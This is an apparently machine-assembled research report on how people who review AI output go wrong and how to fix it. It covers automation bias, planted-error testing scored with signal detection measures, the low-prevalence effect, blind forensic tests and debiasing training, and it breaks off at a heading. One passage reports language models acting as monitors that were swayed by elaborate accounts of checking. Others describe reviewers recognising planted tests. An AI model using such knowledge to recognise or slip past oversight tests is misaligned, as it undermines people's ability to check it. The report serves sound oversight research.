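# Structural constraints on human reviewers of AI, and whether they correct bias better than training

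## How people who check AI go wrong, and the two kinds of remedy

Organisations that use AI systems often have a person check the output before it takes effect. Radiologists read scans alongside software, recruiters go through applicants whom a model has already graded, and paid annotators correct labels that will later train another model. This report calls all of these people reviewers, though the research literature calls them overseers, raters or annotators, depending on the trade. Their errors tend to favour either the system's output or what the reviewer already preferred. An organisation can train its reviewers to judge better, or it can restrict what they see and do while they judge. Whether restriction corrects bias better than training depends a good deal on which error the organisation is trying to remove.

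In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, one after another, each with a figure for the company's carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers controlled the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Participants could accept or reject each figure, and some of those who rejected one also had to correct it. In other review jobs, the reviewer may also rank several candidate readings or escalate a doubtful one to someone more senior.

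Suppose a reviewer has to find the 2023 figure in a table that lists 41,200 tonnes for 2022 and 38,900 for 2023. If the AI offers 41,200 and the reviewer accepts it, that is a miss, which Beck and colleagues call undercorrection. If the AI offers 38,900 and the reviewer changes it, that is a false alarm, or overcorrection. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount the evidence against it, as when the reviewer notices the wrong year above the column but assumes there was a good reason for using it. Anchoring is the influence of a first number on a later judgment. If the table gives only partial figures and the reviewer has to estimate a total, the estimate will tend to be closer to the AI's number than if the reviewer had not seen that number first. A colleague's guess can have the same effect, so removing the words "AI suggestion" from the screen might weaken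 automation bias without reducing anchoring.

Misses and false alarms have to be counted together, because a reviewer who rejects every output will never miss an error. Researchers therefore separate sensitivity (how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones) from criterion (how readily the reviewer calls outputs wrong).

Beck and colleagues explain why attentive people accept a figure that the table in front of them contradicts, borrowing from survey offices, where one clerk checks the codes another has assigned. People save mental effort by using shortcuts, such as judging a source by its first few answers. They are also less strict with a source they like or trust, and they expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume an odd answer has a reason. The experiment supported two of these explanations. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a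 wrong one made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than any demographic trait did, and sceptics caught more errors.

### How large the bias is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is for the result (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It bases this on a 2017 literature review. The report also describes two forms of the bias: people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice.

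Professional experience offers limited protection against following wrong AI suggestions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. It also reports that Spanish police officers using VioGén, a system that scores the risk of domestic violence, accepted its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were using their own judgment or approving recommendations automatically, because good reviewers would also agree that often if the recommendations were nearly always right.

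### The reviewer's prejudice and the AI's

A reviewer may approve a discriminatory decision because they already wanted that outcome or because they adopted the AI's bias. The decision looks the same either way, but a fairer model won't change a reviewer's preference for hiring people from their own country, and a less prejudiced reviewer may still pass on the AI's bias.

A large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows both. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from human resources and half from banking. The professionals judged 528 applicants, real people who had earlier done two tasks. In one, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other,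 they received a loan of 100 units, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to pay back. The human resources staff had to hire people who would do many sums, and the bankers had to lend to people who would repay. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

The researchers assigned the professionals to one of three conditions. In the first, 460 chose without AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model, which used age, education, income and an interview score. The remaining 477 saw grades from a "generic" model, which also used gender and nationality. Its grades strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair model that relying on it would not.

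Participants followed the two models equally. On their own, they had on average favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model, but with the generic model participants favoured men and also chose Italians less often. The longer official report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), makes a weaker claim about gender. When the researchers analysed the grades for individual traits separately, the gender grade had only a marginal influence on choices, whereas the nationality grade clearly shifted them towards Germans.

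The participants mostly did not follow the models. Even when the overall grades differed by two full steps, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bankers with the generic model got back an average of about 110 units per loan of 100, but would have got 120 by following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. "As readily" here thus describes two weak influences, and comparing them could easily miss a modest difference. The experiment does show that a warning about discrimination produced no visible extra caution, and that even light reliance on a skewed model changed who got hired.

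Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices. The researchers had asked each person beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured. The more strongly someone said they preferred women, or Italians, the more often they chose them, and this relationship was about equally steep with the fair model, the generic model and no model. German participants continued to disfavour Italians even when their model ignored nationality.

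Other studies divide the bias differently between people and AI. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of AI in recruitment, describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI systems that preferred some races to others. It reports that participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the AI was only moderately biased, so the prejudice came largely through the AI. People are sometimes fairer than the AI. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, used data from a working recruitment platform and found that recruiters' lists of candidates were more balanced by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation went with fairer results. Limiting how often recruiters could depart from the AI would presumably have done harm on that platform.

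### Constraints, training, incentives and nudges

A structural constraint is a rule in the review process that limits what reviewers see, how they answer, which cases they judge or how often they may give a verdict. Training is instruction or practice meant to change how reviewers judge without changing the process. The EDPS says training should cover how the system works, where it has failed before, what the operator may do about a bad output and what the checking is for. In the same list, it suggests asking operators for their own decision before they see the system's. Although the EDPS lists this with training, it is a structural constraint because it changes the procedure for every operator, whether or not they learned anything from the training.

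Incentives change what a reviewer gains or loses by a verdict but leave the reviewer free to choose it. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy and found no consistent effect. Incentives can also discourage careful review. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees passed notices through without proper review.

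A nudge changes how the options appear without removing any of them or making one noticeably more burdensome. Showing doubtful emissions figures in amber would be a nudge. A large green "accept" button would be a less helpful one, and the EDPS warns that even the colours of a display can incline an operator to accept too quickly. The reviewer can ignore a nudge but not a constraint, such as software that withholds the AI's figure until the reviewer has entered their own. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, since a rule that demands a typed correction still allows the reviewer to reject a figure but makes doing so more work. It counts as a constraint because the reviewer cannot reject a figure without complying.

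A designer can apply constraints at five points, and the emissions task has room for all of them:

- The process can control what the reviewer sees, by delaying the AI's figure or concealing that it came from an AI.
- It can fix the form of the answer, so that the reviewer must choose between two candidate figures, say, or identify the table cell that supports the verdict.
- It can settle which tables get a check, perhaps by drawing them at random, where reviewers might otherwise pick the ones that look suspicious or easy.
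- It can cap how many tables one person judges in a day.
- It can restrict how the verdicts may be distributed, with a minimum share of figures to flag or a maximum share to change.

Some organisations limit overrides without describing the limit as a design choice. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were authorised to override it, but the EDPS describes local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides. Prohibiting overrides sets the limit at zero, which prevents advisers from reversing the algorithm's mistakes as well as its correct decisions.

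The main argument for training is that reviewers may be able to apply it to other tasks. A reviewer who has learned how and where AI systems tend to fail could later use that knowledge on a contract or a medical summary, without anyone redesigning the process first. Training also leaves room for judgment in cases that no rule covers. Bengio and colleagues include teaching people to use AI well among the proposed remedies, but they add that its usefulness depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting. The link between scepticism and accuracy in the emissions experiment is somewhat encouraging, since a course might change attitudes. But Beck and colleagues measured attitudes without changing them, so the link does not show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

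Training depends on the reviewer's own awareness, and the Commission's experiment gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. Participants rated the generic model as no less fair than the fair one, even though the instructions had accurately described both, although a one-off notice is minimal training. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that participants who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people tended to put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, which training in spotting bias does not directly address. The interviewees did ask for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with training and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

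A constraint can work even if the reviewer doesn't notice or admit to a bias. For example, someone who hasn't seen the AI's figure can't anchor on it. But each constraint addresses only a particular source of error. In the Commission's experiment, withholding the AI's grades would have put every participant in the position of the 460 who had no AI. That would have removed the generic model's bias towards men, but not the participants' own preference for Germans.

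## Measuring a reviewer's bias with planted errors

A high approval rate, such as the 95% of VioGén's recommendations that Spanish police officers accepted, can't show by itself whether a reviewer is biased. Suppose an AI gets 30 cases in 1,000 wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those 30. Another reads nothing and rejects 30 at random, which on average stops about one error and throws out about 29 good outputs. Both reviewers approve 97% of the outputs.

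Comparing reviewers with each other doesn't help much either. The careful reviewer and the random one would agree on about 94% of cases, because both approve nearly everything. Two people who trust the AI too much might agree even more often, since they would accept the same mistakes. To find the bias, an organisation needs some cases whose right answers it already knows.

### Planting the cases

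A tester outside the review team collects outputs with known answers, including wrong ones to measure missed errors and correct ones to measure false alarms. In the emissions task, a wrong output might give the previous year's figure, or a subtotal in place of a total. The tester adds these cases to the ordinary queue a few at a time, records the verdicts and removes each case before it takes effect. Reviewers may know that the programme exists, but they shouldn't know which cases are planted.

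The secrecy matters because people may work differently when they know someone is testing them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories received both declared tests and test samples disguised as routine work. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised samples, including false positives and false negatives.

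The tester then works out the miss rate from the planted errors and the false alarm rate from the planted correct outputs. The tester needs to break both rates down by type of case and by the group affected, because an overall miss rate would hide differences between groups. In hiring, for example, the tester could plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality and give both the same mistakenly low grade. If a reviewer corrects the grade more often for Germans than for Italians, the reviewer is adding a bias that the AI's grades didn't contain.

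### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that wrong outputs look more suspicious to a reviewer than correct ones on average, but that their levels of suspicion overlap. The reviewer flags every output above a certain level. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong outputs and that of correct ones. The criterion is the level above which the reviewer flags outputs, measured from the midpoint between those averages.

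d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, or 100% minus the miss rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones has a d-prime of 0. The criterion is positive if the reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs and negative if the reviewer flags them readily.

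Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of planted errors before a course and 80% after it, while false alarms rise from 10% to 25%. The last two columns show the expected results for 1,000 cases, 30 of them wrong.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d-prime | Criterion | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 12 | 97 |
| After | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 | 6 | about 243 |

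After the course, the reviewer flags more cases but is no better at telling the AI's mistakes from its correct decisions. The course prevented six misses and added about 145 false alarms. That could still be worthwhile if a miss means an undetected cancer and a false alarm means a second scan, but the organisation could probably have got the same result by telling the reviewer to be stricter. The same arithmetic applies to bias between groups. If the two rows described one reviewer checking the AI's rejections of applicants from two countries, the reviewer would be equally good at recognising mistakes in both groups but more willing to overturn rejections for one.

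Remedies that give reviewers better evidence, or make them better at reading it, should raise d-prime. These include training in how a particular system fails and hiding the AI's answer at first, because a reviewer anchored on a wrong figure will find it more plausible than it is. Capping workload should keep d-prime from falling as reviewers tire. General warnings, bonuses for catching errors and quotas on flags mainly change how ready reviewers are to object, so they should move the criterion. Some remedies may affect both measures. Having to type a correction discourages rejection, which raises the criterion, but it might also make reviewers read more closely, which should raise d-prime.

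Researchers have started to apply this framework to AI oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the signs of a problem have to be visible in time and the person has to be able to notice them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured sensitivity and criterion directly, but their overseers were five language models, not people. The models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, for example by suggesting an expensive restaurant to someone on a budget. The models could always see a customer review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied only how they labelled the reviews and how elaborate an account of careful checking they attached to the recommendation.

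Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught over 99% of the errors whatever account they saw. In 98% of these catches, they named the requirement that the restaurant actually broke. But longer accounts made some models reject more of the correct recommendations. The most affected model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, yet a test made up only of errors would have given it a nearly perfect score. The two Anthropic models barely changed. People may well react differently to a long account, and the experiment didn't test errors that were hard to see.

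### Why people miss rare errors

As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people are more likely to miss rare targets. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

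Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who looked for a tool among other objects. Ten of them could not change their answers, and they missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays had one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when a fiftieth did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10% in the same conditions. They had often noticed the tool but pressed the "absent" key too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this explained misses in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas their own participants took less than three seconds on average.

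A hospital experiment still found more misses at low prevalence. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% in routine work to 27% in the session, though that difference could be due to chance.

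By the formulas above, the criterion was 0.16 in routine work and −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists called scans abnormal more readily when cancers were common. D-prime was 1.37 in routine work and 1.79 in the session, but with so few planted cases that gap could also be chance. The radiologists also knew that the session was a study, so prevalence may not account for the whole difference. If reviewers of AI are tested in a special session where half of the outputs are wrong, the result will probably understate the share of errors the same reviewers miss in routine work.

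*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence moved the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent" and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift could be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. The shift was greater in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

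A changed criterion may not fully explain the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute them mainly to lapses of attention, which an instruction to flag more might not fix.

How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of AI output might also catch common mistakes but miss unusual ones, which is another reason to compute the rates by type of case.

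Many attempts to counter the effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they haven't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of trials in which targets were common and feedback followed each answer raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* adds two more remedies, but an organisation might reasonably hesitate to give its reviewers false feedback.

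Becker and colleagues scattered extra targets through the task instead of bunching them. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. About half of the students also saw 50 planted displays that all contained a T, which the program circled after the student answered. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than the others did, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planting raised the hit rate on ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%. Planting helped even without feedback, probably because it made the targets seem more common.

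Planted errors can therefore improve the performance they measure. If an organisation stops planting them, it may lose that improvement, and its last recorded scores would then overstate how well its reviewers perform. It is less clear how much planting adds to other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

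### Airport scanners and a crime laboratory

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted threats. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' real bags, and screeners get feedback on whether they found them. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who find less than a minimum share of the planted images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted images on average. Earlier studies had reported rates between 80% and 90%.

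Some evidence suggests that the system improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted it detected more threats than airports that had not, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The hit rate is a flawed measure of skill because a screener can raise it by stopping more bags. Real threats are so rare that an airport could treat the ordinary bags as harmless and use them to estimate each screener's false alarm rate. The same method would work for reviewers of a very accurate AI, but with a less accurate one, too many of the apparent false alarms would be real catches.

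The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, began planting test cases in 2015. Hundl and colleagues describe how its quality staff invent a suspect and prepare the evidence, such as blood with a known alcohol concentration or bullets from a gun that the police were going to destroy. A real police officer agrees to be named on the request for analysis. By 2018 the target was 5% of each section's monthly casework. By the end of that year the centre had planted 973 cases, and analysts had finished 901 of them, all satisfactorily. They had recognised 51 as tests.

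The planted cases also exposed problems outside the analysis. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work, and the centre added a third check. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff. The centre's programme is still running, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026).

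Firearms examiners' measured error rates depend heavily on how "inconclusive" answers are scored. Undark (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found low error rates, but that the examiners had volunteered for a test. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 test cases that Houston's examiners believed were real work. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" in 119 of the 386 comparisons where the items came from the same gun, and in 106 of the 143 where they came from different guns.

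The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as satisfactory when the marks are too poor to support a firm answer. Under that rule the error rate was zero, but it would be about 43% if every inconclusive answer counted as an error. The examiners failed to reach the true answer 74% of the time when there was no match and 31% of the time when there was one. This difference need not reflect a prejudice, since the laboratory deliberately included guns of the same class, which are hard to tell apart. Reviewers of AI who can escalate doubtful cases create the same scoring problem, so the tester should decide how to count escalations before seeing any results.

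### How planted tests mislead

Reviewers sometimes recognise a planted case. In Houston, the handwriting on some submission forms was too neat for a police officer, and one examiner thought the fired evidence looked "too clean". The quality staff began to write more messily or with their non-dominant hand. Analysts now get a gift card when they correctly identify a test and pay $1 when they guess wrong, and they must explain what gave the case away. Their explanations help the staff improve the fakes, but Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that this scheme has also made analysts very alert to the programme.

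The airport system has a similar weakness. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for images projected onto loose items in trays and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to spot such images may get good scores without getting better at finding weapons. A tester can check for this by asking reviewers to say when they suspect a test, or by seeing whether they catch clumsy fakes more often than convincing ones of similar difficulty.

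Another common problem is too few planted cases per reviewer. Someone who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true hit rate from about 50% to 95%. For 80 of 100, the range is roughly 71% to 87%. If a reviewer judges 50 cases a day, with 5% of them planted and half of those wrong, collecting 100 planted errors takes 80 working days. Measuring separate rates for two groups of applicants would take twice as long. The mammogram study planted only about eight cases per radiologist, too few to show which radiologists needed help. Evans and colleagues treated the whole practice as a single reader because they could not control which radiologist saw which case.

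When there are too few cases, individual scores swing from month to month and perfect scores are common. D-prime can't be computed from a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. Caruso and colleagues therefore replace 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the rate, so 10 out of 10 becomes 95%. This correction doesn't make the estimate any more certain.

The planted errors may also differ from the real ones. In their second experiment, Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got better at finding that kind but not the other. Reviewers whose tests always involve a figure from the wrong year might similarly learn to check the year and go on missing wrong units. They would score well on the tests, while complaints, appeals and re-reviews of randomly chosen real cases kept turning up other mistakes.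 One safeguard is to build the tests from errors that have already got past a reviewer. The hospital study included mammograms of this kind, which radiologists had passed as normal a year or two before a later scan revealed the cancer.

A planted case can also get into the real system. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) recorded that the Houston laboratory had accidentally uploaded two DNA profiles from its blind tests to CODIS, a DNA database that police use to look for suspects. In AI review, a deliberately wrong label could end up in training data, or an invented applicant could take a real person's place on a shortlist. The tester therefore needs to keep a list of every planted case where reviewers can't see it, and to check that each case has been removed.

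## What training reviewers achieves

Airports retrain screeners who miss too many planted threats, and an organisation could likewise retrain reviewers who miss too many of an AI's errors. In the emissions task, the shortest retraining would be a warning in the instructions that people tend to trust machines too much. An AI literacy course would explain how the system reads a table, where it tends to go wrong and how to check its answers. Reviewers could practise on tables with known answers and learn after each verdict whether they were right. They could also study the system's known errors, such as a set of tables from which it took the previous year's figure.

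These forms of training may not have the same effect. A warning is easy to give, but professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment showed no extra caution after being warned about their model's bias. Studying known errors should help reviewers spot those errors, though Becker and colleagues' results suggest it may not help them spot others. The most encouraging evidence is for practice with feedback, but most of it comes from studies of general biases in judgment, not of people checking AI.

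### Games and videos about bias

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared a computer game that took about an hour with a half-hour video. A research agency that serves the US intelligence services paid for the work, which covered six biases that affect intelligence analysts. The first of two experiments dealt with three of them:

- confirmation bias, or favouring evidence that supports what one already believes
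- the bias blind spot, or thinking oneself less biased than other people
- the fundamental attribution error, or explaining behaviour by a person's character when the situation explains it better.

The second experiment covered anchoring, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks), and projection (assuming that other people think as one does).

In the first game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that are prone to the biases. After each of three levels, experts on screen explain the biases, and players get feedback on how biased they were, then answer practice questions. The video explains the same biases, shows them acted out and suggests ways to avoid them, but viewers get no practice or personal feedback. The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video, and 243 people completed the training session in the first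 experiment and 238 in the second. Participants answered questions measuring the three biases before the training, straight after it, and online two or three months later.

| Biases | Training | Reduction straight after | Reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, blind spot, attribution error | Game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| Confirmation bias, blind spot, attribution error | Video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
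| Anchoring, representativeness, projection | Game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Anchoring, representativeness, projection | Video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

The game taught only three of the six kinds of confirmation bias that the questions tested, but eight weeks later players still did better on the other three than they had before playing. This gives some reason to hope that reviewers can apply their training to new tasks.

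Anchoring is the bias most relevant to a reviewer who sees the AI's figure first. The game and the video reduced it about equally well, and most of the improvement remained after 12 weeks. However, the anchoring questions weren't very reliable by the usual standards, and answering them is quite different from checking an AI's output.

People who knew more about the biases were not necessarily less prone to them. Straight after the first experiment's training, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising the three biases and telling them apart, while the players scored 59. But the players' own answers were less biased. An organisation that compares training courses by quizzing reviewers about automation bias could therefore pick the less effective one.

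Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from answering similar questions a second time, although this can't explain why participants improved more with the game than with the video. About a fifth of the participants dropped out before the follow-up.

### The racing case

People may do well on a bias test because they know it is one. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the first game helped when nobody mentioned bias. HEC Paris, a French business school, offered its graduate students the game as free training in managerial decisions. Each student later worked through a business case in an ordinary class, with a different teacher, and had no reason to connect the case with the game.

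In the case, the student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Racing has the higher expected payoff as long as engine failure looks unlikely. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed before, and alone it suggests no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures in races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two will see that an engine is almost certain to fail in the cold on race day. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986.

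Trained students were less likely to make the wrong choice, which was to race, but most still did: 58.8% of the 182 who had played the game, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet played it. These percentages make trained students 19% less likely to race, which matches the abstract on the journal's website, though another copy of the abstract gives 29%. Students who had played the game six or seven weeks earlier did about as well as those who had played it within the previous 11 days.

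Sellier and colleagues didn't randomise the training. Students picked their own sessions, so the more careful ones may have signed up earlier, and the trained group did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking. To address this, the researchers compared students who trained just before the case with students who trained just after it. Among the 50 who trained within a day of the case, half of those who trained before it chose to race, compared with 86% of those who trained after it. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, though the groups were small.

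A harder problem is that the case had only one right answer, and it was the cautious one. Students who had merely become more reluctant to take risks would have done as well as students who read the graphs better. Trained students were less confident, but the researchers found that this did not explain their choices. The students' written reasons do not settle the question. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, but they did not clearly give more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, which was the reason to withdraw. A second case in which racing was the better choice would have helped to separate better judgment from greater caution.

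### How far the effect carries

In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) searched for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or in a realistic situation unlike the training, and found 12. All 12 tested whether the effect lasted, and most of those that used games found that it did. Only one, possibly the racing case, tested whether people applied what they had learned in a different setting. Eleven of the studies used games or videos, and these covered many of the same biases and kinds of decision. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

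A later review covers far more experiments but finds a much smaller effect than the games had. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) collected 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students for their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. Training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with control groups, so the average trained student did better than about 60% of the others. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having a high or unclear risk of distorted results and also found some risk of publication bias. Part of the difference from the games may be due to the control groups, since a comparison with untrained students removes any gain from taking a similar test twice.

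Both reviews leave open whether training works on professionals, who may have less to learn or be less willing to learn it. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave 71 of the analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for one European government a 40-minute session, with a talk about biases and a group exercise using the same racing case. Confirmation bias fell by about as much among the analysts as among 118 master's students, and it fell both for questions about national risks and for unrelated ones.

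The researchers tested people just before and just after the session and had no untrained group, so the result shares the main weakness of the earlier game experiments. After the session, the analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions. The analysts who became more willing to admit their own bias were not the ones whose confirmation bias fell most. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest link between the two changes, but it doesn't support the idea that making reviewers aware of a bias is what reduces it.

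### Courses against prejudice

Employers have more experience with another kind of course, meant to stop people from discriminating by race or gender. CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, reviewed 38 studies from workplaces, courts, hospitals and schools in *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement*. It found that anti-bias training may raise awareness or change what people report believing, but doesn't consistently lead to fairer decisions. CREST adds that organisations often choose this training because it is easy to introduce and signals good intent.

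That finding doesn't necessarily contradict the success of the games, because the two bodies of research mostly measured different things. The game experiments tested people with questions written to reveal a bias, whereas CREST looked for fairer outcomes in decisions such as shortlisting and clinical recommendations. The questionnaires alone could not show whether players would choose differently in the racing case, which the game researchers also tested.

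Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, looked for both personal prejudice and imitation of the AI among their 528 résumé screeners. Participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so participants who were paying attention would reject that candidate and have to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers made sure the four qualified candidates had similarly good work histories, and signalled race through names and memberships of student and ethnic associations.

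Without AI advice, participants favoured the white candidates about half the time for high-status jobs such as construction manager. When the AI recommended only white candidates for those jobs, participants favoured them 90% of the time. When it recommended only the other candidates, participants favoured the white ones 9% of the time. Participants also copied a milder bias almost exactly, favouring white candidates in 75% of cases when the AI did so in about 74%.

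Some of what a course might teach offered little protection. Participants with hiring experience, or with more knowledge of AI in hiring, did not make detectably different choices. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them in some conditions. Wilson and colleagues nonetheless see promise in teaching people to judge an AI's quality, because participants' opinions of the recommendations affected how far they followed them.

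The experiment also included something like anti-bias training. Some participants took an implicit association test before they saw the résumés, and the others took it afterwards. The test compares how quickly people pair each racial group with high and low status as they sort words and pictures. Those who took the test first were about 13% more likely to make choices that went against racial stereotypes. They chose more Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, for instance, and fewer Asian candidates for low-status ones.

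The 13% figure is only a trend. Taking the test first changed how much a job's status affected participants' choices, but no comparison between particular groups was statistically significant. The researchers also didn't report that the test had a different effect when the AI was biased, so the test may have weakened people's own stereotypes without helping them resist the AI's.

The test is also only a stand-in for training. Wilson and colleagues included it because many employers use it in courses on unconscious bias, but it takes about five minutes, was designed to measure associations, and doesn't teach people how to compare résumés or how AI systems go wrong. Participants' scores did not predict whom they chose, so the test may have worked mainly as a reminder that race could be influencing them. They reviewed the résumés straight afterwards, and a reminder could easily wear off by the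 following week.

### Doctors who had taken an AI course

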